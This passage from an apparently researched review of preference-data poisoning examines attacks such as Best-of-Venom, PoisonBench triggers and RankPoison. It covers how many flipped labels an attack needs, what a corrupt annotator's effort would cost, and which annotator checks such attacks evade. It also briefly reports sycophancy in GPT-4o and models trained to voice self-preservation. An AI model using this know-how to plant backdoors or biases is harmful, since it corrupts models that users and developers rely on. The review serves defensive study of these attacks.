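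The researchers next trained an 11-billion-parameter model, FLAN-T5 XXL, in repeated rounds of best-of-N. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the researchers trained the model on those picks. Any slight preference for the brand therefore affected the next round's answers. In most experiments, a single round could double the share of answers that mentioned the name in the desired tone.

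After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks met the researchers' definition of success, which required a rising trend and the desired mention in at least 10 percent of top-ranked answers. In ten of the twelve attacks that used praise, the desired mention appeared in at least 95 percent of answers. No attack that used criticism came close, and five stayed at 3 percent or less.

The starting model explains part of this difference. Best-of-N can only pick from answers the model has written, and every attack succeeded when the model mentioned the name in the desired tone more than 5.3 percent of the time before the first round. Baumgärtner and colleagues had raised that share by also adding the attacker's answers to the SFT data, so their attacker controlled both training stages, as Rando and Tramèr's did. The poisoned reward model was still necessary, because a clean one rarely picked the attacker's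 answers unless most of the 32 candidates mentioned the name.

The most successful attacks would be the easiest to catch. Anyone who tried a chatbot that praises Pfizer in 95 percent of its answers, including answers about unrelated subjects, would notice within a few minutes. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest limiting the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not test this. They base their claim that the attack is stealthy on the reward model's accuracy and on the similarity between the poisoned and original answers, so the claim applies to a developer who checks the data but never reads what the finished model writes.

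### Twenty-two models under the same attack

A trigger can keep such mentions out of ordinary conversations. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonBench* on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. They poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic's comparisons, about 4,800, by adding the question "What do you think?" to the prompt and a mention of Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration to the preferred answer. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

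| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
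| Qwen-1.5 14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

Without the trigger, most of the 22 models mentioned the targets about as often as clean models did. Size does not explain why some models were more vulnerable than others. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was far more vulnerable than the 13-billion one, but the 14-billion version of Qwen-2.5 was more vulnerable than both the 7-billion and 32-billion ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and earlier training may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

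Much of the spread may come from the trigger. For the Tesla attack on Llama-3 8B, the increase was 5.6 points with the trigger used in the table, 96.6 with SUDO, and 93.6 with the phrase "energy saving mode". The word "please" worked on neither of the two models tested with it. A low score in the table may therefore mean only that a model did not pick out the trigger used there. The researchers tried five passes over the data for two targets, and Yi-1.5 9B still stayed below 10 points on both, but they did not test it with other triggers.

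Low scores also depend on the training stage. When the researchers moved the poison from the DPO data to the SFT data, the average increase for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points. Under DPO, even a high poison rate can have weak effects, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which used a version of the PoisonBench procedure with 10 percent poison.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line is:

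ln(f) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

Here f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison rate written as a fraction, so 3 percent is 0.03. The formula predicts mentions in 0.06 percent of answers with no poison, 0.25 percent at a poison rate of 1 percent, 4.5 percent at 3 percent and 79 percent at 5 percent. Each additional half percentage point of poison roughly doubles the mentions.

The researchers' formula predicts that a poison rate of 0.1 percent would raise mentions of Tesla only from 0.06 to 0.07 percent, which contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The danger it describes is that a developer would see almost no effect over a wide range of poison rates, and then mentions would rise suddenly. The formula also cannot hold over the whole range. For Llama-3 8B and Trump, it predicts that 189 percent of answers would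 contain the name at a poison rate of 3 percent. For Qwen-1.5 14B and Tesla, it predicts 6.5 percent at that rate, about a tenth of what the main experiment found.

### Damage to helpfulness and honesty

The other half of PoisonBench flips labels to make a model worse in one respect. It uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The attacker picks pairs of answers that are about equally good overall but far apart on the targeted quality, adds the trigger, and flips the label. The poison rate was 5 percent, or about 3,100 comparisons.

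| Targeted quality | Smallest drop among 22 models | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Instruction-following | 15.3 | 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

The drops are in points assigned by a separate reward model. For scale, Llama-3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness in a related test without a poisoned trigger. Model size seems to matter more for this attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average drop rose with each increase in size, from 16 points for the smallest model to 33 for the largest, although a more capable model also starts with a higher score and so has more points to lose.

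Fu and colleagues describe honesty and truthfulness as more resilient, but the honesty result may be due to the data they used. In their published example, a user asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. The answer that supplies the summary gets the lowest honesty score, and the one that objects that no such book exists gets the highest. Flipping that label teaches the model to do what the user asked, which is hardly dishonest. If many of the pairs resemble this one, the experiment is weak evidence of how hard it would be to train a model to lie.

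Fu and colleagues also tried dates as triggers. They poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3 8B's helpfulness score fell from 63 to 27 for the poisoned years, and it stayed low for 2026 and 2027, which weren't in the training data. An attacker could use this to make a model deteriorate after its release. Fu and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other aims afterward. But the model learned to link later years with worse answers because the attacker put that rule in the labels, and nothing in the experiment gave it an aim to hide.

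### Ratings from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who is an ordinary user and upvotes false answers. This attacker cannot write the answers, so the prompt has to make the model produce false ones some of the time. The researchers' prompts asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5, which they used only to check this step, gave the false statement 43 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 47 percent of the time.

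After training on such ratings, Zephyr-7B did quite differently on multiple-choice questions and on open ones:

| What the attacker wants | Multiple choice, 200 poisoned ratings in 2,000 | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that an invented animal exists | 65% | Usual answers, even with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
| False financial news | 81% | Usual answers, even with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
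| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60%, with 200 poisoned ratings |

For facts, the right-hand column does not support Hillel and colleagues' claim that ratings can make lasting changes to what a model knows. A model that picks "this animal exists" from two options, but gives its old answer when someone asks about the animal, has not learned much about it. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 10,000, false content appeared in only 16 percent of open answers.

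The coding attack worked because the model could already write both safe and unsafe versions of the code, so the ratings only had to make the unsafe version more likely. The unsafe code does what the user asked, so a user might run it without noticing the missing check. Of the three aims, a hostile user could most plausibly achieve this one.

The results on facts were weak partly because the attack relied on answers the model wrote itself. When the researchers put the false claims directly into the training data, with the same share of poison, the model repeated them in 93 percent of open answers. A labeling vendor that can insert records can therefore influence what a model asserts much more than a user who can only rate its answers.

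### Honest labels can amplify a bias

Ratings can push a model in an unwanted direction even when nobody is attacking it. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. People who like being agreed with may sincerely prefer sycophantic answers.

In other cases, the labels reinforce a trait that the annotators do not like. A label records which answer the annotator chose but not why, so training also reinforces whatever regularly accompanies good answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to exploit this. When a prompt contained the common phrase "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and used the word "AI", and the rest were poor and did not use it.

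GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human annotators. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 percent of the time. Yet in 41 percent of the resulting comparisons only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.1 percent only the losing one did. A survey with human judges gave similar figures, 36 and 1.3 percent.

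Training on these honest labels raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent, under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N with 16 candidates raised it from 20 to 60 percent. The effect depended on the quality gap between the two kinds of answer. When the biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-N raised the rate from 11 to 33 percent, and when they were no better, it did not raise the rate.

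Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases, and all nine became more common. The biases included praise for Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, claims that one sex is superior, and statements in which the model seeks to preserve itself or acquire resources.

Most of the amplification in the main experiment seems to come from the model's own habit of putting the word "AI" in its better answers, and corrupted preference data account for only part of it. Four independent reward models that did not favor the word also picked the biased answers, because those answers were better. When the researchers used the biased comparisons to train two ordinary models without this habit, use of the word rose only from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. Still, a small amount of biased data may matter. When the biased pairs made up 5 percent of an otherwise ordinary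 dataset, best-of-N amplified the bias about as much as with the full biased dataset.

Hahm and colleagues say that alignment tampering requires no dataset poisoning. It requires no poisoned preference labels, but the researchers created the bias themselves by training the model on specially written examples, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a bias. The more immediate risk is an attacker who supplies answers and lets other people judge them. A company that writes example answers could mention a client's brand only in its best work. Honest annotators would then favor the brand without knowing it, and checking their labels would not reveal the problem, because each label would be correct.

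### Does promoting a brand change a model's values?

Wu and colleagues raised the score of one text, but a model can favor a text without favoring anything the text recommends. RankPoison changed a habit of style. Neither changed what a model values in the ordinary sense, because a value guides choices in situations unlike those in which someone acquired it and holds up when it conflicts with other goals.

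Best-of-Venom comes closer, because its reward models learned to favor an attitude toward a name as well as the name itself. Baumgärtner and colleagues compared pairs of answers that mentioned the same name, one in the tone the attacker wanted and one in the opposite tone. Reward models trained on poisoned Anthropic data scored the attacker's tone higher in about 92 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for clean reward models. But the attacker's data included this kind of contrast, so the result doesn't show that the reward models could apply what they learned to anything new.

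These studies mostly counted mentions of a brand and judged their tone, which can't distinguish a preference from a habit of praising the brand. A better test would use questions where the facts count against the favored brand. Researchers could ask a model trained to praise Coca-Cola what a person with diabetes should drink every day, or ask a model trained to praise Shell to compare its safety record with a competitor's. If the model still favored the brand, and did so on types of questions absent from the poisoned data, it would be fair to say that its preference had changed.

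The same caution applies to the self-preservation result. Hahm and colleagues measured only the model's text, so they showed that it writes more about wanting to continue existing, but not that it acts on this. The insecure code is better evidence of changed behavior because writing the code is itself an action, though it too is a single habit in a narrow setting.

Whether the model "prefers" a brand in any deeper sense matters little to an advertiser, because a chatbot that mentions the brand favorably in one relevant answer out of ten could be worth a great deal of money either way. The distinction matters more to an attacker with a political aim, who would need the model to take the same side across thousands of questions that the poisoned comparisons didn't cover.

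## What mathematical analysis says about the number of labels needed

For models simple enough to solve exactly, mathematical analysis can show whether a better attacker could have managed with fewer corrupt labels, and how many the same attack would need with ten times as much honest data. An experiment can show only that a certain amount of poison changed a certain model. In these simple models, the number of corrupt labels needed to shift behavior on ordinary prompts grows in proportion to the number of honest ones, though this may not hold for attacks that use a secret trigger.

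### A model simple enough to solve

The theory represents each prompt and answer as a fixed list of numbers, called features. In a language model, these would be the few thousand numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + wₙfₙ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, the f's are the features and the w's are the weights. The equivalent for DPO is a log-linear policy. It computes a similar weighted sum for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to e raised to that sum. Training adjusts only the weights.

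This resembles training the last layer of a network while freezing the rest. Developers usually train more of the network, so the features change too. The simplification is useful because, under mild conditions, exactly one set of weights fits a given set of labels best. An analyst can therefore start from the model an attacker wants and work back to the labels that would produce it.

### What one flipped label does

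*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyzes how flipping one preference label affects DPO training with a log-linear policy. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Every comparison contributes to the gradient, and training settles where the contributions sum to zero.

Let Δ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let m be the gap by which the current policy scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The comparison then contributes:

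with the honest label: −β × sigmoid(−m) × Δ

after a flip: +β × sigmoid(m) × Δ

The two gradients differ by β × Δ, because sigmoid(m) and sigmoid(−m) add up to 1. If m is 2, the honest label pulls with a strength of 0.12 and the flipped label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.88. If m is 0, both strengths are 0.5. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the policy has learned so far. The paper caps the length of each answer's feature list at 1, so Δ has a length of at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Trim-K, a defense against flipped labels, relies on the same property.

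This result is relevant to the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which poisoning was most effective on pairs with a wide gap. A flipped label on such a pair carries more weight, but the honest label it replaces would have carried correspondingly less. In the simplified model, the attacker therefore gains nothing from a wide gap by itself but does gain from a large difference between the two answers' features. This is consistent with the idea that the selected pairs worked because of their content.

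### The minimum number of flips

Suppose the attacker has a particular policy in mind. With honest labels alone, training would not settle there, because the gradient at that policy is not zero. Call this leftover gradient g and its length ‖g‖. It measures how hard the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. The flips must cancel all of g, and each flip can cancel at most 2β of it, so:

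flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

An attacker who accepts a policy close to the target can leave a small part of the gradient, of length ε, uncancelled. The minimum number of labels then falls to (‖g‖ − ε) / (2β).

The earlier example of 100 people judging one pair works the same way, with a single number in place of a list. Suppose 80 people prefer A, 20 prefer B, and the attacker wants the reward model to score the two answers equally. When the scores are equal, each label pulls with a strength of 0.5, so the labels for A pull with a total of 40 and those for B with a total of 10. The attacker has to cancel the difference of 30. Each flipped label changes the balance by 1, so this takes 30 flips, as before. With 800 labels for A and 200 for B, it would take 300.

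In a larger hypothetical case, 40,000 comparisons have an average gradient of length 0.05β at the attacker's target. Without the regularization term that the paper adds to the loss, the total gradient has a length of 2,000β, so the attacker must flip at least 1,000 labels, or 2.5 percent of them. If the developer collected 400,000 comparisons of the same kind, the average would stay the same, but the total would be 20,000β and the attacker would need at least 10,000 flips. More honest data therefore raises the number of flips needed without changing the share.

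0.05β is an invented figure, and a real attack would probably take many more flips than the minimum. A thousand flips are enough only if every flipped pair has the largest possible feature difference and all the differences point in the same direction. If the differences were at right angles to one another, a thousand flips would have only about 32 times the effect of one.

The attacker also has to use the pairs already in the dataset, and it may be that no set of flips on those pairs produces the target. The researchers assume that a suitable set exists and note that checking this is NP-hard, meaning no known method is efficient in every case. In one test on real data, they guaranteed a solution by flipping seven randomly chosen labels out of 50 and using the resulting policy as the target, but an attacker with a specific brand or slogan in mind has no such guarantee.

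Lowering β would not necessarily protect a model. It weakens each flip if g is fixed, as the paper points out. But without regularization, every honest comparison's contribution to g contains the same factor β, so lowering β weakens the honest labels too. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made their trigger stronger, which is consistent with this.

A similar rule holds for a linear reward model. Flipping one label shifts the model's gradient by Δ, so an attacker needs at least ‖g‖/2 flips. This result covers only the reward model, not the later step in which PPO uses its scores to change the language model's behavior.

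Neural networks are harder to analyze. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives an exact formula for the effect of a flip on a neural policy, but the effect depends on the network's current weights, and the cap of 2β no longer applies. A zero gradient at the attacker's target would show that training could settle there, but not that it would get there. The minimum of 1,000 flips therefore illustrates how the numbers grow and is not a safety margin for a real model.

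### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka and colleagues take an attack that already works and calculate the smallest change in labels that would produce the same reward model.

Their method relies on the fact that a linear reward model does not depend on every label separately. For each feature, one can add up the differences between the two answers in every pair, weighting each difference by the share of annotators who preferred the first answer. This gives one total per feature, and any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same fitted reward model. The attacker's problem is then:

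minimize the total change in the labels, provided that every feature total matches the original attack's and every share stays between 0 and 1

This is a convex program, a type of optimization problem with no false low points, so standard software can find the best solution.

A case with one feature shows how an attacker can get the same result with fewer flipped labels. Suppose the reward model uses only length, and the original attack flips four pairs whose answers differ by 50 words. Flipping one pair whose answers differ by 200 words in the same direction would change the total length difference by the same amount and produce the same reward model. If the model also had a feature for politeness, the replacement would have to match the total for politeness too. Each extra feature adds a condition like this, and each extra comparison gives the attacker another label to adjust, so attacks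 need the fewest flips when there are few features and many comparisons. In the researchers' tests on synthetic data, attacks could be carried out with fewer flips once there were about five comparisons per feature.

They also tested the method on real language models, starting from RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer. The original attack flipped 5 percent of the labels. The table shows how many of those flips the method avoided, and how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

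| Dataset | Model | Features | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| | Llama-2 13B | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Anthropic's data, 160,800 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
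| | Llama-2 13B | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings were larger on the larger dataset and for models with fewer features, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than any of the models had features, the method saved nothing.

The reduction in flips on Anthropic's data overstates the improvement, because the attack that used fewer flips was also weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30 percent fewer flips but had only half the effect on length. In theory the two attacks should have produced identical models, but Kusaka and colleagues had to round fractional label changes to whole flips, and they trained the entire network with DPO although their calculation treats the features as fixed. The attacker would also need the whole dataset and a good estimate of the model's features, which rules out most annotators.

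Even the largest reduction leaves about 5,600 flips out of 8,040. With this method, the number of flips needed also still grows with the dataset. If a developer duplicated every comparison ten times, the attacker would have to change each feature total by ten times as much, so the attack with the fewest flips would need ten times as many.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to an existing set can never reduce the number of corrupted labels an attack needs. This doesn't show that larger language models are safer, because a larger model's features are not just a smaller model's features with more added. When training can change the features themselves, the attacker might in the worst case have to match a single total instead of thousands, which would take far fewer corrupted labels. But many different reward models would then fit the labels equally well, and the attacker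 could not control which one training produced. The researchers consider this worst case too pessimistic to use as an estimate.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who can inject records can use answer pairs that are not in the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyze how many comparisons such an attacker must add to honest data to produce a chosen policy. They assume that the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired feature difference.

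For RLHF with one answer per prompt, their result implies that the following number of injected comparisons is enough:

(λ‖w‖² + 2N‖w‖) / 0.28

N is the number of honest comparisons, ‖w‖ is the norm (length) of the weight vector of a reward model that would produce the attacker's policy, and λ sets the strength of a regularization term that keeps the weights small. The number of injected comparisons grows in proportion to N. If ‖w‖ is 1 and λ is negligible, it comes to about seven for every honest comparison, or nearly 290,000 for 40,000 honest ones.

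Adding that many comparisons guarantees success, but fewer might be enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites the result as evidence that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows linearly with the dataset, which treats a sufficient number as a necessary one. Nika and colleagues prove a minimum for DPO, but their formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons. With 40,000 honest comparisons, the minimum is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless λ times the squared distance between the target's weights and the starting policy's exceeds about 11,000. Without regularization, the formula never gives a useful minimum.

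The same weakness affects their conclusion that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. The proof uses the DPO minimum, so it supports the conclusion only for small datasets or very distant targets.

The gradient argument for flips gives a better minimum for injected comparisons. If the features have the same cap, each injected comparison can also shift the DPO gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) of them. If the average gradient stays the same, this minimum grows with the amount of honest data, as it does for flips.

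Injected labels also have less effect as the model's predictions move toward them. In the 80-to-20 example, reaching a tie takes twice as many added votes as flips, but moving the gap to −0.41, in B's favor, takes 100 added votes but only 40 flips. An attacker who injects comparisons can partly offset this disadvantage by writing answers whose features differ widely.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

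Research on other stages of training seems to contradict these proportional minimums. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

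The researchers found much the same in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama-3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest. They caution that other formulas might fit as well. In a separate test over the same range of dataset sizes, after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German following a trigger.

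The proportional minimum might not apply to a trigger, because the honest data never contain it. In the earlier simplified reward model, honest comparisons set a, the penalty for harm, but have no effect on b, the amount by which the trigger offsets that penalty. If the attacker wants only to make b large, the honest data do not pull the model away from that target, and ‖g‖ is zero for a dataset of any size. Regularization would pull b back toward zero, but the strength of that pull does not depend on the amount of honest data. The attacker would therefore need the same number of triggered comparisons to overcome it with 40,000 honest comparisons as with 4 million.

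This reasoning comes from a toy model and does not prove anything about language models. A neural network does not store the trigger's effect in a separate weight, so training on honest examples can disturb it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success almost to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

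Another detail of the fine-tuning experiment makes its results harder to apply to preference labels. The researchers always used as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and they enlarged the dataset only with harmless instructions, which do little to counteract the poisoned examples. A developer who enlarges a harmlessness dataset adds comparisons that favor refusal, which might weaken the trigger more than harmless instructions do.

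Souly and colleagues did not test preference training. Settling the question for reward models would require keeping the same 212 poisoned comparisons and varying the number of honest harmlessness comparisons. Until then, the most useful question is how many honest comparisons would work against the change the attacker wants.

| Attacker's aim | Honest comparisons that resist it | How the number of corrupt labels probably grows | Basis |
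|---|---|---|---|
| Change every answer, such as its length | Nearly all | With the whole dataset | Proof for linear models |
| Promote one brand or answer | Those about that brand or answer | With the data on that subject | Extension of the proof |
| Use a common word as a trigger | Those whose prompts contain the word | With the number of such prompts | Extension of the proof |
| Use a secret trigger | Few or none | Hardly at all | Toy model, plus experiments on other training stages |

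The table helps explain why some experiments needed far more flipped labels than others. Flipping about 90 labels was enough to promote one answer in a reward model, because few other labels concerned that answer. The attacks that made every answer longer flipped between about 3,200 and 16,000 labels.

The share can still matter for a secret trigger if the developer does not use all the data. A developer who trains on a random 40,000 comparisons from a pool of 400,000 would keep only about a tenth of the poisoned ones. Likewise, a PPO run that draws a set number of prompts from a larger pool would include fewer with the trigger. The argument that a fixed number of poisoned labels is enough is therefore stronger for the reward model than for the policy.

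### From labels to working hours

It is hard to tell from a poison rate how much work an attack involves, so the table estimates the hours needed for four attacks, assuming each comparison takes two, five or ten minutes. Two minutes might be enough to choose between short answers, while ten would allow time to write a prompt and read two long replies.

| Attack | Corrupt comparisons | At 2 minutes each | At 5 minutes each | At 10 minutes each |
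|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote one answer in a reward model | 90 | 3 hours | 7.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Plant a universal jailbreak trigger in a reward model | 212 | 7 hours | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| Plant a universal jailbreak trigger in a policy with PPO | 2,126 | 71 hours | 177 hours | 354 hours |
| Make all answers longer with RankPoison | 16,000 | 533 hours | 1,333 hours | 2,667 hours |

If each comparison takes five minutes, one person working full time could supply the 212 comparisons in half a week and the 2,126 in a little over a month. An attack using the larger number probably also requires some poisoned SFT data. The vendor would pay for the annotator's time, so at $30 an hour a corrupt annotator would earn about $530 for the 212 comparisons that compromise the reward model.

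An annotator who wanted to avoid suspicion would mix corrupt labels with honest ones. If one label in ten were corrupt, supplying 212 corrupt labels would require 2,120 comparisons, or about 177 hours at five minutes each. Supplying 2,126 would take more than 1,700 hours, which is close to a year of full-time work for one person or about a month for ten people. A project that lasts only a few weeks, or that limits how much each person can label, would prevent a lone annotator from completing the larger attack but not the smaller one.

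Someone who can edit the finished dataset, such as a vendor's employee or an intruder, would not need these hours. They could flip 2,126 labels with a short program, and flipping RankPoison's 16,000 would take hardly any longer.

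## Checking annotators and vendors before training

Developers can check preference labels in several ways before training on them. Most of these checks come from older kinds of paid labeling, such as sorting photographs, where questions have right answers and the usual problem is carelessness. They work less well on matters of taste and against people who know what the checks detect.

| Check | Who it can catch | Who it misses |
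|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | Someone who flips many labels at random | Someone who flips labels only on chosen prompts |
| Agreement between annotators | Someone who often votes against a clear majority | A group that votes together |
| Reliability models | A lone annotator who is usually wrong | A large group, or someone with few corrupt labels |
| Several votes on each comparison | A small minority of colluders | A vendor that supplies every voter |
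| Searches for linked accounts | One person running many accounts | Colluders who agree only on their target |
| Identity checks | Users of false or rented accounts | A real, verified person who takes a bribe |
| Records of who labeled what | Someone who edits labels after delivery | Someone whose own choices are dishonest |

### Hidden test questions

A hidden test question looks like ordinary work, but the developer already knows the right answer. Suppose an annotator flips a random 20 percent of labels and would otherwise get every test question right. The chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 questions is:

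1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

Honest annotators make mistakes too, so a developer cannot dismiss everyone who gets one question wrong. An honest annotator who errs on 5 percent of test questions has a 64 percent chance of missing at least one question on a 20-question test. If the developer acts only on four or more errors, about 1.6 percent of these honest annotators fail. But only about 71 percent of attackers fail if they make the same honest mistakes and also flip a fifth of the labels. With 100 questions and up to 11 errors allowed, fewer than 1 percent of the honest annotators and more than 99 percent of the attackers fail.

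Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, partly because annotators can attack a small set more easily. They hired 90 annotators through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, and compared test questions that contained an open instruction, such as to select the first option, with test questions that looked like ordinary comparisons. The questions that looked like ordinary comparisons better separated annotators who did well on the rest of the work from those who did badly.

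The researchers chose realistic test questions by taking the comparisons on which a reward model was most certain. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. This method doesn't test annotators on close calls. RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, skips clear-cut pairs, so an annotator who followed its rule would pass nearly all of these tests.

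An annotator who flips labels only on prompts containing a secret trigger would pass every test question, because none of them contains the trigger. Where annotators write their own prompts, a developer could instead occasionally insert an obviously bad reply into the conversation. That reply might follow a prompt containing the trigger, but if the annotator preferred it, a single bad choice would still look like an honest mistake.

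Test questions also change how annotators behave. In the mathematical model that Liu and colleagues analyze, the developer pays a bonus to annotators who pass, and each annotator puts in just enough effort to stay near the pass mark. Adding questions therefore reduces uncertainty about the result much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed. An attacker could do the same and flip only as many labels as the pass mark allows.

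### Agreement between annotators

If a comparison has no right answer, the developer can check annotators against one another. How much agreement to expect depends heavily on the task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol and gave identical labels on 70 of 100 comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two of them agreed only 56 percent of the time, although all had passed two attention checks.

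Some studies instead report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters reached a kappa of 0.52 on 400 comparisons of dialogues about dementia care, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All three figures come from small checks in papers on other subjects, so they illustrate the range of agreement but don't establish a normal rate for commercial work.

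This range matters because flipped labels are harder to detect when honest annotators disagree more often. If two honest annotators agree with probability a, and one of them starts flipping a random share f of labels, their agreement falls by f × (2a − 1). The table shows the effect of flipping 20 percent of labels. Its last column gives how many shared comparisons are needed for the fall to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance.

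| Type of comparison | Honest agreement | Agreement after 20% flips | Shared comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument persuades | 56% | 53.6% | About 1,700 |
| InstructGPT's labeling task | 73% | 63.8% | About 93 |
| A hypothetical clear-cut task | 90% | 74% | About 14 |

Agreement checks can quickly expose random label flipping when one answer is plainly better. On matters of taste, where an attacker might want to promote a brand or a political position, an annotator could finish a project before the checks had enough data.

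A developer can also have an expert inspect part of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) calculated how many labels the expert would need to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes clicks at random. On three of four public datasets, even an ideal expert who knew how the whole population would vote would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator. That is between a tenth and half of the 1,000 labels an annotator might produce in a week. The researchers point out that a company able to afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labeling.

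The calculation assumes that annotators have no bad intent, but it also covers an attacker who clicks at random. Half of random clicks land on the answer the person would have chosen anyway, so clicking at random on a fifth of comparisons has the same effect as flipping the labels on a random tenth.

As a cheaper alternative, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving an annotator some comparisons twice. Let η be the share of comparisons that the annotator treats carefully, and let δ measure how unstable careful judgments are. The two labels then match with probability:

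η × (1 − δ) / 2 + 1/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats the same label 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of comparisons does so 86 percent of the time. The method doesn't require an expert or agreement between annotators. But it can favor a disciplined attacker, because someone who always picks the answer that praises a certain brand will make the same choice twice.

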